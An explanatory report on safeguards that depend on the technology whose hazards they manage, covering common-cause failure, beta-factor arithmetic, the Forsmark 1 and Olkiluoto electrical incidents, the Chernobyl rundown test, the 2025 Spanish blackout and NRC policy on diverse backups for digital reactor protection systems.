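# Safety fields that used a hazardous technology to manage its own hazards

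## What it means for a technology to guard against its own hazards

Some safety fields guard against a technology with tools that depend on that same technology. A virus scanner is a program that looks for harmful programs, and forest managers burn land on purpose so that a later wildfire finds less fuel. Which fields have done this, and how well did it work? The fields are nuclear power, software engineering, computer security, wildfire management and the policing of payments and welfare benefits. Between them they supply eight past cases with a record long enough to judge:

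- backup systems in nuclear plants that share the plant's electricity
- digital shutdown systems and automated fault detection in nuclear plants
- separately written programs that check one another
- antivirus software built from captured malware (malicious software)
- security software that crashed the computers it protected
- worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, released to remove other worms
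- prescribed fire
- automated fraud detection in payments and benefits

A present-day example is the AI monitor, an AI model that developers use to review what other AI systems do and to flag or block it. In *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, Hendrycks (2024) treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering and draws general lessons from aircraft and nuclear power plants. How far such lessons apply to AI depends on whether the older safeguards relied on the hazardous technology in the way an AI monitor relies on AI, and a safeguard can rely on it in several different ways.

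### Four kinds of dependence

A self-referential safeguard is one that depends on the technology whose hazards it manages. This dependence can take at least four forms, each with its own way of failing.

A safeguard may share a supply with the hazard, such as electricity, data, or a platform like an operating system. Nuclear plants are the standard example, because the pumps and instruments that protect the reactor need electricity like the rest of the plant. The shared supply is dangerous because one electrical fault can disrupt the plant and disable its protection at the same time. Criterion 17 of *10 CFR 50 App A*, the US regulation that sets general design criteria for reactors, requires both an onsite and an offsite electric power system, each able to keep the core cooled in an accident if the other is out.

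The safeguard may also be the same kind of technology as the hazard. Software that checks other software has bugs of its own, and attackers can sometimes use it to break in. Reactor designers encountered this problem late because older protection systems contained little or no software. According to *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994), the growing use of software in protection systems had by then made simultaneous failures of several channels an important issue.

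In a third form of dependence, people build the safeguard from examples of the hazard. Antivirus companies write detection rules from captured malware, and banks train fraud models on past frauds. These tools do not have to run on the same machine as the hazard, but their makers can only use examples that somebody has already caught and labeled. A new fraud that looks like ordinary spending may go undetected, and mistakes in the old labels carry over to the new model.

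Last, the hazard itself may serve as the safeguard. A computer worm that deletes another worm spreads over the same networks and can clog them. A prescribed fire can escape. Unlike a backup generator, these safeguards can cause the same harm they are meant to prevent.

Most of the eight cases combine more than one form:

| Case | Shared supply | Same kind of thing | Built from records | Hazard put to use |
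|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear backup systems | Electricity | | | |
| Digital shutdown and fault detection | Electricity, sensors | Digital equipment checks digital equipment | | |
| Separately written programs | Often one specification | Programs check programs | | |
| Antivirus software | Operating system | Software inspects software | Captured malware | |
| Security software that crashed computers | Operating system | Software guards software | Known attacks | |
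| Worms against worms | Network | Code removes code | | A worm |
| Prescribed fire | | | | A fire |
| Fraud detection | Payment and benefit data | Automated checks on automated systems | Past frauds | |

The nuclear cases fit the definition least well because nuclear fault detection does not use fission. They qualify only through shared power, shared sensors and digital equipment that checks other digital equipment. A reader who takes "the technology" to mean fission could reasonably remove both nuclear rows from the table. They are worth keeping because nuclear engineers have spent decades measuring how much harm a shared dependence does, and they have better numbers for it than most other fields. Fraud detection also fits loosely. A thief with a stolen card number need not use machine learning, so the link between the hazard and its detection is the payment data and the automation around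 it.

### Redundancy, diversity and fail-safe design

One way to guard against a part failing is redundancy, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) glossary defines as providing alternative equipment, identical or not, so that any single item can do the job whatever state the others are in. An example is installing two pumps where one would be enough.

A second pump protects against a worn bearing in the first but does little against a flood in the room where both stand. Such a flood can cause a common-cause failure, which the IAEA defines as the failure of two or more structures, systems or components from a single event or cause, such as a design error, a maintenance error or a natural event. The IAEA reserves a narrower term, common-mode failure, for cases where the parts also fail in the same way, although engineers often use the two terms interchangeably. The Atomic Energy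 Commission, the predecessor of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), already listed systematic, non-random failures of redundant elements as a matter for further consideration when it adopted its design criteria for reactors.

*Common Cause Failures*, a set of lectures on risk assessment by Rausand, divides a common cause into a root cause, which explains why one item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several did. In Rausand's example, either of two pressure sensors may break at random, but if both read the pressure through one tap and solids plug it, neither will detect a dangerous rise. A calibration error that affects both sensors can have the same result. Searching for coupling factors means looking for similarities, and Rausand's list of typical ones includes the same design, software, maintenance staff and location. For a self-referential safeguard the search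 is short, because the definition already includes a similarity, or at least a connection, between the safeguard and the hazard.

The usual remedy is diversity, which means doing the same job by different means so that one flaw does not affect them all. The IAEA's examples are different working principles, different manufacturers and different design teams. A reactor that shuts down on either a pressure limit or a temperature limit has diversity of function, because it can still shut down on temperature if the pressure sensors fail. As the NRC summarizes it, Criterion 22 of the US design criteria requires designers to use diversity "to the extent practical" to keep the protection function from being lost. That wording does not set an amount, and every extra design has to be bought, tested and maintained. A later research report for the NRC addressed the question "how much diversity is enough?"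 Itproposed strategies that combine different diversity attributes, with difference of technology as the main one.

A fail-safe system goes into a safe state when it loses power or signal. For example, a leak in a train's air line applies the brakes. Criterion 23 requires reactor protection systems to fail into a safe state or into another state that the designer has shown to be acceptable. Where fail-safe design works, it makes a shared supply much less dangerous, because losing the supply triggers the protection.

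Designing a technology to fail into a safe state works only if that state requires no further action. A prescribed fire can't be switched off, and a reactor that has shut down still produces heat, so its cooling pumps need electricity after the chain reaction has stopped. If a virus scanner breaks, it must either let every program run or block them all, and neither is safe for a hospital.

### What a common cause does to the arithmetic

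A channel is one complete path from sensor to protective action. If two channels each fail when needed with probability q, and their failures are independent, both fail with probability q². To account for shared causes of failure, engineers most often correct this figure with the beta-factor model, which adds a single number, β. Rausand defines β as the fraction of all item failures (here, channel failures) that have a common cause.

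The model divides each channel's failure probability into a shared part, βq, and a private part, (1 − β)q. Both channels fail if the shared cause strikes, or if each happens to suffer its own private fault. Adding the two routes gives

P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The sum is approximate because it counts twice the very rare occasions on which both routes occur together.

If each channel fails once in a thousand demands (q = 0.001) and one failure in twenty has a common cause (β = 0.05), the shared term is 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 and the private term is 0.00095², or about 0.0000009. Their sum is about 0.000051, some 50 times the 0.000001 expected if the channels failed independently. The shared term accounts for about 98 percent of the total.

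Halving q only halves the joint failure probability, but would quarter it if the channels failed independently. Adding a third identical channel lowers the probability only from 0.000051 to 0.00005. Using a different kind of second channel helps far more. Suppose the backup fails independently of the main channel but ten times as often, once in a hundred demands. Both then fail with probability 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, a fifth of the figure for the identical pair. As a rule of thumb, a fully independent backup is better than an identical one as long as its own failure probability is below about β. With these numbers, an independent check that misses one time in twenty-five is a better backup than an identical channel that misses one time in a thousand.

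The value of β therefore matters a good deal, and it is hard to know. Engineers set it using expert judgment, a checklist or data. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, offers a checklist of about forty yes-or-no questions on topics such as physical separation, staff training and diversity. Rausand reports that the checklist gives values between 0.5 and 5 percent for logic solvers, the units that decide whether to act, and between 1 and 10 percent for sensors and the equipment that carries out the action.

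Operating experience gives similar values. In *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, a study of US nuclear plants for the NRC, Ma and Kvarfordt (2022) used data from 1997 to 2015 to estimate a 0.02 probability that a failure disables both of two redundant components. Data from 1991 to 2005 had given 0.04. Their measure counts failure events, whereas Rausand's β counts failed items. Two double failures in a hundred events make up about 4 percent of the failed items, so the 0.05 in the worked example is a fairly ordinary value.

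Individual figures vary widely around the average. For the traveling screens that keep debris out of a plant's water intakes, Ma and Kvarfordt's figure rises to 0.15 when extreme environmental stress plugs them, as one would expect when the same storm fills the same river with weed. Estimates also vary by cause for a single type of machine. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the estimate for a pair of motor-driven pumps failing to start at about 1.1 percent over all causes and about 3.5 percent where the cause is environmental.

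The beta-factor model has known defects. It assumes that a common cause disables every channel at once, so it cannot represent an event that disables two of three, though real failures are often partial. In groups of three components, Ma and Kvarfordt put the probability that all three fail together at 0.005, against 0.02 for both members of a pair. A third component therefore helps, but far less than the thousandfold gain expected at q = 0.001 if failures were independent. Rausand also criticizes the model for holding the total failure rate fixed, which means that when an engineer removes a common cause and lowers β, the calculated rate of independent failures rises.

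The NRC's database also leaves out failures caused by equipment outside the component's own boundary, such as a shared power supply. If a power cut stops two pumps, the database does not record this as a common-cause failure of the pumps. Risk analysts are supposed to model the power cut as a separate event. A low β for pumps is therefore no evidence that they are safe from a shared electrical fault. Ma and colleagues make a similar distinction for digital equipment. When redundant copies of a program fail together, the failure fits the classical idea of common-cause failure, but when one digital fault disables several components across different systems, analysts should trace its effects connection by connection.

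Better plants have also made β harder to estimate. US nuclear plants recorded 32.8 common-cause events a year in 1997–2001 and 3.3 a year in 2017–2020, and Ma and colleagues expect the shortage of failures to make future estimates steadily harder. Such failures matter even when they are rare. In a 2008 report for the Swedish nuclear regulator, *Erfarenheter från International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange-projektet (ICDE)*, Lindberg, Johansson and Nyman noted that they still dominated many Swedish and foreign risk analyses, and gave a 2006 event at the Forsmark 1 reactor as an added reason for the work. Failure data of this quality are rare for worms, fires and fraud filters, so β is more useful there as a concept than as a measured value.

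### When such a safeguard counts as a success

A safeguard that uses a hazardous technology against its own hazards succeeds if it prevents more harm than it causes, but that judgment depends on what it is compared with. Even a poor safeguard may be better than none, since stopping some infections or frauds is usually better than stopping none. Testing whether it was worth relying on the hazardous technology requires a comparison with a safeguard that depends less on it. That standard is harder to meet, and a safeguard can be better than nothing for years without anyone making the second comparison.

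The harm a safeguard causes is easy to undercount. It includes direct damage, such as a crashed computer or an escaped fire, and false positives, which are alarms or blocks when nothing is wrong. False positives can fall on people who gain little from the safeguard, such as a family whose benefits stop because of a faulty match while the savings go to someone else. People may also take more risks because they believe the safeguard works.

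False negatives, the real problems that a safeguard misses, reduce the harm it prevents. Counting them requires ground truth, an independent record of what happened, which is much more available in some fields than in others. Banks learn of many missed frauds because customers report charges they did not make. There is no record of the wildfires that a controlled burn prevented, so fire researchers have to estimate the effect by comparing treated and untreated land.

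The more independent alternative has its own drawbacks. Clearing brush by hand or machine costs more per acre than burning it in much terrain, and an analyst can read a suspicious program line by line but can't read the millions of files that a scanner covers in a day. By the rule of thumb above, the alternative can be less accurate than the original safeguard and still be the better one to pair with it. But it must work at the scale and speed of the hazard. People could never check every card payment, for example, because a bank must approve or refuse each one within seconds.

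## Backup systems in nuclear plants that share the plant's electricity

A nuclear plant's cooling pumps need electricity even after the reactor shuts down. Control rods can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive products of earlier fissions keep giving off heat as they decay. This decay heat falls to about 1 percent of the full-power level after an hour, according to KSU (2007), the training company of the Swedish nuclear industry. For a reactor such as Forsmark 1 in Sweden, which produced about 2,900 megawatts of heat at full power, that is about 29 megawatts, enough to boil away about 40 tonnes of water an hour. If nothing replaces the water, the fuel eventually overheats and melts.

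### From the grid to the batteries

In normal operation, Forsmark 1's turbine generators fed both the 400 kV national grid and the plant's own equipment. If the grid failed, the generators could keep supplying only the plant, which engineers call house-load operation. If the generators stopped, the plant could draw power from the grid or from a separate 70 kV regional line. Four diesel generators backed up these sources, with a gas turbine as a last resort.

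Diesel generators take several seconds to start, and the reactor's instruments cannot be without power for that long. Each of the plant's four parallel safety trains, lettered A to D, therefore had an uninterruptible power supply (UPS). A UPS has a rectifier, which turns alternating current into direct current and keeps a battery charged, and an inverter, which turns direct current back into alternating current for the equipment. When the incoming supply fails, the battery feeds the inverter without interruption. Any two of the four trains could supply all the plant's emergency power.

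The four trains provide redundancy, and the mix of grid, diesel and battery power provides diversity, but the sources are not fully independent. A diesel usually needs battery power for its controls and for the breaker that connects it. A surge from the grid or the main generator can also pass through the transformers to every train. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth of Electrical Systems* (2013) warns that most operating plants normally feed their safety systems from the ordinary plant supply, so an overvoltage there can lead to a common-cause failure. Designers had protected plants well against lightning but had paid less attention to surges driven by a generator or the grid, which reach 110 to 200 percent of normal voltage and carry far more energy.

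### The Chernobyl rundown test

Large cooling pumps need more power than batteries can readily supply, so there is a gap between the loss of outside power and the diesel generators taking over. The designers of the RBMK, the Soviet reactor type at Chernobyl, proposed to fill this gap with the plant's own turbine. A turbine that has lost its steam keeps spinning for a while, and its generator can power pumps as it slows. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*, the test of 26 April 1986 was meant to find out whether the slowing turbine would supply enough electricity until the diesels were ready.

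The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which engineers call INSAG-7, gives the best account of the test and reprints the findings of a Soviet commission. Engineers had tried the scheme at Chernobyl's unit 3 in 1982 and found that the generator could not maintain the required current for long enough. They ran further tests with modified equipment in 1984 and 1985. Unit 4 had gone into service in December 1983 without a test of this supply, although its design relied on the supply in an accident. The commission criticized the test programme's safety measures but found "nothing wrong with the programme itself", because its main idea was to test emergency conditions as realistically as possible.

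The accident came from the reactor and the way its operators ran it. The test called for 700 megawatts of heat. The Kiev grid controller requested a delay, and the reactor's power later fell suddenly. The operators could stabilize it at only 200 megawatts, but they went ahead with the test. In that state, more steam in the cooling water raised the power, which made more steam. The operators had also withdrawn almost all the control rods. Each rod had a graphite section hanging below it, and as a fully withdrawn rod came down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly strengthened the reaction there. Thirty-six seconds after the rundown began, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Three seconds later, the instruments registered a runaway rise in power.

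The IAEA judged that inserting the rods was probably decisive. It noted that engineers had found this fault at another RBMK plant in 1983 and left it uncorrected. The rundown may also have contributed, because four of the eight pumps were slowing with the turbine, so less water flowed through the core and more of it boiled. Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, replied in Nuclear Engineering International that this effect was too small to matter. Even if it did matter, the IAEA lists other faults, such as a pump failure or a burst fuel channel, that could have set off almost the same accident. Chernobyl is therefore poor evidence against using a slowing turbine as a backup, but it shows the risk of testing an emergency supply on a live reactor whose behavior the testers do not understand.

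### Forsmark 1, 25 July 2006

At Forsmark the backup supply itself failed. A maintenance crew opened a live disconnector in the 400 kV switchyard outside the plant, and the resulting arc short-circuited two of the three phases. The switchyard's protection should have isolated the fault in about a tenth of a second, but an error in preparing the work delayed it. By then the magnetizing current in the plant's generators was too high, and when the plant disconnected from the grid, the voltage inside it jumped to 118 percent of normal (Duchac and Noël, 2011, *Disturbances in the European Nuclear Power Plant Safety Related Electrical Systems*).

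Two seconds after the short circuit, the UPS units in trains A and B shut down. Their internal protection allowed 85 to 110 percent of normal voltage, and the surge was well outside that range. With the inverters off, the batteries could no longer power the equipment.

The plant ran on its own generators for about half a minute, until both turbines had tripped. As they slowed, the frequency of the current fell. A protection device should then have opened the generator breakers and let the 70 kV line supply the safety equipment. Workers had replaced this device in 2005 and connected its phases in the wrong order, and they did not find the mistake when the device was tested afterwards. The safety busbars, the conductors that distribute power to each train, were cut off, which triggered the diesels. All four started, but the speed control on each ran on power from the UPS in its own train, and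 the diesels in trains A and B could not connect.

The loss of power in two instrument channels also triggered a full reactor shutdown, the fail-safe response the designers had intended. But it affected the system that lowers the reactor's pressure, whose designers had not considered losing more than one UPS. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, the system's logic opened relief valves, which let steam escape from a reactor that had only half its emergency pumps working. The water level fell to 1.9 meters above the top of the core before it recovered.

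The control room operators lost screens and could not see the position of half the control rods. They concluded from the neutron detectors that the reactor had shut down. After 22 minutes they restored power to trains A and B by hand, and after 45 minutes they confirmed that the reactor was stable. Two trains had cooled the core adequately throughout.

### Why four trains had one weakness

All four trains at Forsmark had the same kind of UPS and protection, and all four received the surge. Within each train, the battery and the diesel counted as separate sources, but the diesel could not connect without the UPS, so a fault that disabled the UPS disabled both. KSU suggests that trains C and D survived because small differences in their circuits softened the surge, while Duchac and Noël say that nobody knows why. Designers had not included any differences for that purpose. The beta-factor model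 cannot represent the loss of two trains out of four, so it is little help in judging how close the plant came to losing all of them.

Modernization had made the weakness worse. The UPS units had replaced rotating machines that needed more maintenance but tolerated surges better. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Status of OECD/NEA Country Regulatory Responses to the Forsmark-1 Event* (2011) describes this change as part of a wider trend. According to Reisch's *At Forsmark Multiple Safety Layers were Effective in protecting the reactor* (2006), the plant's staff had tested the new units one at a time but never together. Earlier practice had been to disconnect the grid and watch how the whole onsite supply responded. Another plant of very similar design had already made its diesels independent of the UPS, but Duchac and Noël think Forsmark's staff probably never heard about it.

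The formal safety analysis had not covered such an event either. It assumed a loss of outside power together with the loss of one train. Engineering standards of the time required analysts to consider open circuits, short circuits and loss of power, so an analyst who followed them could easily have missed the effects of excessive voltage.

The incident released no radioactivity, but Nuclear Engineering International reported that it was rated level 2 on the seven-level International Nuclear Event Scale because of the common-cause failure of the emergency supply. Greenpeace said that a reactor without power could melt down within two hours, while Reisch called the excitement "much ado about nothing". The plant's owner and the Swedish inspectorate, SKI, jointly estimated that if all four diesels and the 70 kV line had been lost, the operators would have had 40 to 60 minutes to restore power,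 with limited fuel damage possible. After eight hours without power, a meltdown would have been very likely. The 70 kV line was in fact available, so the reactor was well short of a meltdown. Reisch concluded that the layers of protection worked, but that conclusion depends on trains C and D having survived, which was partly luck.

SKI made repairs a condition of restarting Forsmark 1 and 2. Its list, which Nord Pool (2006), the Nordic power exchange, passed on to the market, included:

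- a battery-backed network that could withstand higher voltages
- a secure electrical supply for the diesels
- control-room displays that would survive a loss of power
- a gas turbine that operators could control from the control room

Forsmark 1 restarted on 29 September, with the whole site under special supervision. Oskarshamn 1, a reactor with a similar UPS arrangement, stayed shut until January 2007 while its owner rebuilt the electrical system, according to SKI and SSI's *Safety and Radiation Protection at Swedish Nuclear Power Plants 2006* (2007). Duchac and Noël found about 120 reports of electrical disturbances at nuclear plants worldwide from the mid-1980s to 2008, and 47 percent involved a loss of power to safety busbars. Reporting was voluntary, so the figures cannot be used to calculate a failure rate.

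### Olkiluoto 1, May 2008

Less than two years later, Olkiluoto 1 in Finland had a voltage surge. This one started inside the plant, when a fault in the equipment that magnetizes the main generator suddenly applied full excitation. As the plant disconnected from the grid, the generator voltage rose above 150 percent of normal, well beyond the Forsmark peak.

The surge damaged a different safeguard at Olkiluoto, the flywheel system on every main circulation pump. Each pump had a flywheel generator beside it, which stored energy in a spinning mass so that the flow of water would die away slowly after a power failure. The Chernobyl engineers were testing a similar idea on a larger scale. At Olkiluoto, the flow dropped faster than it should have, and parts of the fuel briefly lost their film of cooling water. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency knew of no damage to equipment on the safety busbars.

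Olkiluoto lost all of its flywheel systems, while Forsmark lost half of its redundant units, so Olkiluoto fits the beta-factor model's all-or-nothing assumption better. Olkiluoto's diesels also depended on the UPS in the same way as Forsmark's. The Swedish repairs to the UPS would not have saved Olkiluoto's flywheels, because the vulnerable part was elsewhere. Operators of a plant with one electrical network have to find each vulnerable part separately or have some protection that does not use the network.

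### Designs that need no supply

Control rods are the oldest protection of this kind. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the rods above the core, and if the current fails, the rods fall in under their own weight. Forsmark's rods enter from below, so a hydraulic system drives them up into the core within seconds.

Chernobyl also shows that a fail-safe device depends on its designers knowing which state is safe. The plant's RBMK reactors were designed to drop all their control rods if the plant lost power completely. But with the rods fully withdrawn and the core in the wrong condition, dropping them would at first have increased the reaction.

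Control rods stop the chain reaction but don't remove decay heat. Some plants add pumps that run on steam from the reactor and need only battery power for their controls. Passive cooling relies even less on electricity, using gravity and the natural rise of warm water to carry heat away. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency says that passive plants may be able to perform their critical safety functions without much alternating current, but that owners may still want emergency power because using the passive systems can be costly. A surge has far fewer ways to disable passive systems. However, most existing reactors were built around electric pumps, and adding a backup is much easier than replacing the cooling system.

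After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, where a tsunami flooded the backup power equipment, the agency also called for portable power supplies. These would sit far enough from the plant to escape the same hazard, and crews would bring them in and connect them directly to critical equipment.

### The Spanish blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025 the electricity system of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and all seven Spanish reactors lost outside power at once. Four had been running, and the other three had already shut down but still needed cooling. The *Summary Report on the Events and Actions of the NPPs* (2026), from the Spanish nuclear regulator CSN, reports that the four running reactors shut down automatically as the grid frequency fell, and that emergency diesels started at every plant and supplied the safety busbars.

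At Trillo, which was refueling, three of the four safety diesels started and the fourth did not. Another emergency diesel then started and supplied the failed diesel's busbar. Redundancy handles isolated faults like this well. The plant's rules required only two working diesels at the time, so the failure did not endanger the plant.

Outside power took between 5 and 15 hours to return. Three plants lost some of their restored lines again because the grid was unstable, and at Trillo this happened four times on one line. The grid operator's restoration procedures assumed a local failure with a working network nearby, and crews often had to repeat steps. The diesels therefore had to run for many hours, far longer than the gap the Chernobyl engineers had hoped to fill.

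The blackout was a severe and realistic test of how plants handle a loss of supply, and the Spanish plants passed it. It was a weaker test of how they handle surges, because the generator voltage at Almaraz II peaked at 108.6 percent of normal, just within the 110 percent that the UPS units at Forsmark could tolerate.

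## Digital shutdown systems and automated fault detection in nuclear plants

Most American reactors went into service with analog protection systems, in which a varying voltage represents a pressure or temperature and a dedicated circuit compares it with a limit. Digital systems convert the measurement to numbers and run a program on them. They are more accurate than analog circuits and can test themselves, but engineers often run several functions on one processor and copy one program into several channels. This sharing makes digital systems self-referential, though only in the limited sense that applies to all the nuclear cases.

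### How four channels vote

A reactor protection system shuts down the reactor or starts emergency cooling when a measurement crosses a set limit. In a common design, four channels each have their own sensor and processor. Each processor compares its reading with the limit, and the system shuts down ("trips") the reactor if at least two of the four vote to do so.

Requiring two votes is a compromise between false positives and false negatives. Suppose each of the four channels has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to vote for a needed trip, and the same chance of voting for one when nothing is wrong. If one vote were enough to stop the reactor, the probability of a false shutdown would be about 0.004. The two-vote rule lowers this to about 0.000006, because there are six pairs of channels and each pair has a one-in-a-million chance of erring together. The system would miss a needed trip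 only if at least three channels failed, which has a probability of about 0.000000004. The rule also lets technicians take one channel out of service for testing while the other three keep voting.

This arithmetic assumes that the channels fail independently. If one channel failure in twenty has a cause common to all four, the shared term of the beta-factor model is 0.00005, the same as for two channels and more than 12,000 times the figure for independent failures.

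Identical software is an obvious common cause of failure. For example, a program might discard any pressure reading that jumps by more than 20 percent in a second because its programmers assumed that only electrical noise could cause such a jump. In a real pressure surge, all four channels would discard correct readings at the same moment, and none would vote for a trip. Neither fail-safe design nor a timer that trips a channel when its processor freezes would help, because the processors would still be running and receiving power and signals.

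According to the NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), any digital system that is not relatively simple has too many potential failure mechanisms to test fully, so a defect can stay hidden until a particular event or plant condition triggers it. The NRC considers a system potentially vulnerable to common-cause failure if its redundant divisions share requirements, a design or software, or have unidentified connections. Such a failure can also start a safety function when it is not needed, much as the loss of two power supplies opened relief valves at Forsmark.

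### When the regulator requires a separate backup

The NRC's main remedy for common-cause failure in digital systems has been a backup that works by different means. In July 1993 its commissioners addressed these failures in a policy, which is less binding than a regulation. According to Dorman (2022), *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, an applicant had to analyze a common-cause failure of the digital system during each event in the plant's accident analysis. If the failure could disable a safety function, the applicant had to provide a diverse means of protection. The control room also needed separate displays and manual controls for the critical safety functions.

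The policy was lenient in some respects. The NRC considered such failures too unlikely to be part of a plant's design basis, so applicants could analyze them with realistic assumptions instead of deliberately pessimistic ones. The backup did not have to meet the standards for safety equipment, and the staff's later guidance accepted manual action by an operator if there was enough time.

In SECY-22-0076, an August 2022 paper, Dorman, the NRC's executive director for operations, asked the commissioners for more flexibility. Under the proposal, an applicant could omit a backup by showing that a common-cause failure was not significant to risk, or that other design measures dealt with it adequately. The staff would accept a bounding assessment, in which analysts assign the failure a deliberately high probability and calculate how much the risk of core damage rises. For the most important safety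 systems, they would not accept a calculation that good design had made the failure improbable. Dorman wrote that "current experience is insufficient to establish confidence" in such probabilities.

The commissioners approved the proposal with edits on 25 May 2023. The final text, in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Veil, 2023), now requires a diverse backup only if a common-cause failure is significant to risk and the applicant has not shown that other measures are adequate.

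The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, had also wanted to apply risk arguments to the separate displays and controls in the control room. The staff refused because operators would need those displays and controls to run the critical safety functions by hand after a common-cause failure. The commissioners kept the requirement for them but let applicants propose another approach if the plant has a comparable level of safety.

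NRC staff updated their review guidance in May 2024, but the argument continued. The NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026) lists a workshop with NEI on 13 February 2026 about common-cause failure in modified safety systems. One agenda item was how operating data can help define "credible, realistic failures". Two draft volumes of the NRC's *Protecting Against Hazards from Common Causes in Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2026) followed on 5 March.

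### The dispute over compulsory diversity

Campbell (2022), in *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations*, argued the industry's case on behalf of NEI. When the NRC wrote its policy, the nuclear industry had little experience with digital equipment and few standards for developing software. Campbell argued that both gaps had since closed. The cost of diverse systems discourages plants from replacing obsolete equipment with something better. One utility reported that digital upgrades had reduced the rate of trips linked to feedwater controls by 95 percent, and the rate linked to turbine controls by 83 and 74 percent in two reactor types.

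These figures suggest that digital controls can work very well, but the data come from one utility and from control systems that run all the time. A shutdown system acts only when something has gone wrong, so a hidden defect has few chances to appear. A good record in feedwater control is therefore only weak evidence about a shutdown system's reliability. Fewer trips are still a safety benefit, since every trip puts demands on the cooling equipment.

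Campbell also argued that diversity may not remove the error that matters most. Research on nuclear plant events had identified mistakes in system requirements as the leading contributor. If a specification tells programmers to discard sudden jumps in pressure, a second team that follows it will build the same flaw into the backup, and both systems will pass their tests. This is a strong objection to a backup that uses the same specification, but a much weaker one to a backup that trips on temperature, or to a button that an operator can press after reading a separate gauge. Software engineers have also run experiments on how often separately written programs share errors, which bear on how much protection a second program adds.

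As an alternative, Campbell recommended modern hazard analysis, in which engineers systematically search a design for unsafe conditions. In one line of research, engineering teams received digital designs with known defects without being told about the defects. The teams found them earlier than the original designers had, or dealt with them adequately. Campbell did not say how many designs the teams examined. Because the defects had already come to light, the results also do not show how many others such an analysis would miss.

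Campbell also argued on legal grounds that designers may use techniques other than functional diversity, because Criterion 22 of the US design criteria calls for "design techniques, such as functional diversity". That reading fits the wording, and the 2023 policy largely adopts it. Campbell's remaining objection was that extra systems add complexity, which aviation experts had linked to errors that led to aircraft accidents.

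The case for a backup rests on uncertainty about how likely a shared software failure is. Even a crude backup can be worth having if it is independent, but its value depends on that probability, and nobody can confirm a figure such as 0.00005 for software. This uncertainty makes the staff's caution reasonable, but it also makes it hard to show that any particular backup is worth its cost.

### The operating record

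The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (NUREG/CR-7313, June 2026) has the best recent data on digital failures. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory searched 1,580 of the reports that US plants must file about significant events, covering 2016 to 2023, and found 43 that involved digital instrumentation and control. Hardware was at fault in 23 and software in 20. Digital failures caused 19 of about 340 unplanned reactor trips.

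The number of digital events reported rose from five in 2016 to eight in 2023. Their share of all reports rose fourfold, from 1.37 to 5.56 percent, mostly because the total number of reports fell from 364 to 144. If the total had stayed at 364, eight events would have been 2.2 percent. The researchers did not test the trend for statistical significance, and with so few events the increase could easily be chance.

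Turbine controls accounted for about 21 percent of the digital failures, feedwater controls for 19 percent, and reactor protection systems for 7 percent. Errors in design or modeling caused 45 percent of the software failures. Wrong logic settings caused 25 percent, and wrong configurations or limits caused another 25 percent. Copies of the same program can share all of these faults.

An earlier review by Brookhaven National Laboratory, which the NRC summarizes, looked more directly at common causes of failure. It covered January 2005 to May 2016 and identified 97 digital events among 618 candidate reports. The reviewers classified 18 of them as potential or confirmed common-cause failures. In one event, a hardware failure in a safety calculator at Palo Verde 2 in 2005 could have affected several redundant channels.

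Eighteen out of 97 is about 19 percent, but this figure is not comparable to the 2 to 5 percent that engineers commonly use for β, because Brookhaven counted potential failures as well as actual ones and included systems with no redundancy. Minor faults in a single channel also often go unreported, which raises the apparent share of serious events.

The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, reached a more reassuring result in a 2008 study of events from 1987 to 2006. In 27 of 49 events in safety systems, the redundant channels shared a defect, but none of the 49 was an actual common-cause failure of a whole safety system. A shared defect does harm only when certain conditions trigger it, and a safety system may operate for decades without meeting them, so the study does not show how the systems would behave in a rare accident.

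Liu, Ma and Lane (2026), in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, describe the limits of the newer data. They searched for words such as "digital" and "software", so they could have missed reports that used other terms. Borderline cases depended on their judgment, and they did not report how often two reviewers would agree. The databases also lack consistent counts of installed devices, operating hours and demands. Without these counts, nobody can tell whether a rise in failures reflects less reliable equipment or more equipment in use.

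Plants' less serious problems go into a separate industry database, where the Idaho team found 636 failures from 1997 to 2023 that may have been digital. The cause was unknown in 88.5 percent of the hardware-related events and 61.2 percent of the software-related ones. Some plants have not known which of their equipment contained software. In one case from a European review, staff discovered years after installation that relays controlling emergency diesel generators contained software.

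### Finding faults by comparing sensors

Plants also use software to look for equipment faults before a safety limit is reached. *Technical Considerations in the Application of Advanced Condition Monitoring* (Godbole, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an approach in which an algorithm uses sensor data to estimate what the readings would be if the equipment were healthy. The algorithm then compares the estimate with the actual readings, and a persistent gap raises an alarm.

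In a hypothetical loop, a heater adds 840 kilowatts to water flowing at 10 kilograms a second. Heating a kilogram of water by one degree Celsius takes about 4.2 kilojoules, so the temperature should rise by 840 / (10 × 4.2) = 20 degrees. If the water enters at 30.0 degrees, the model predicts 50.0 at the outlet. In this example, the outlet thermometer reads 50.8.

If single readings normally scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, one reading that is off by 0.8 degrees is unremarkable. The average of 25 independent readings has a standard deviation of about 0.1 degrees, so a gap of 0.8 degrees in that average is eight standard deviations and very unlikely to be noise.

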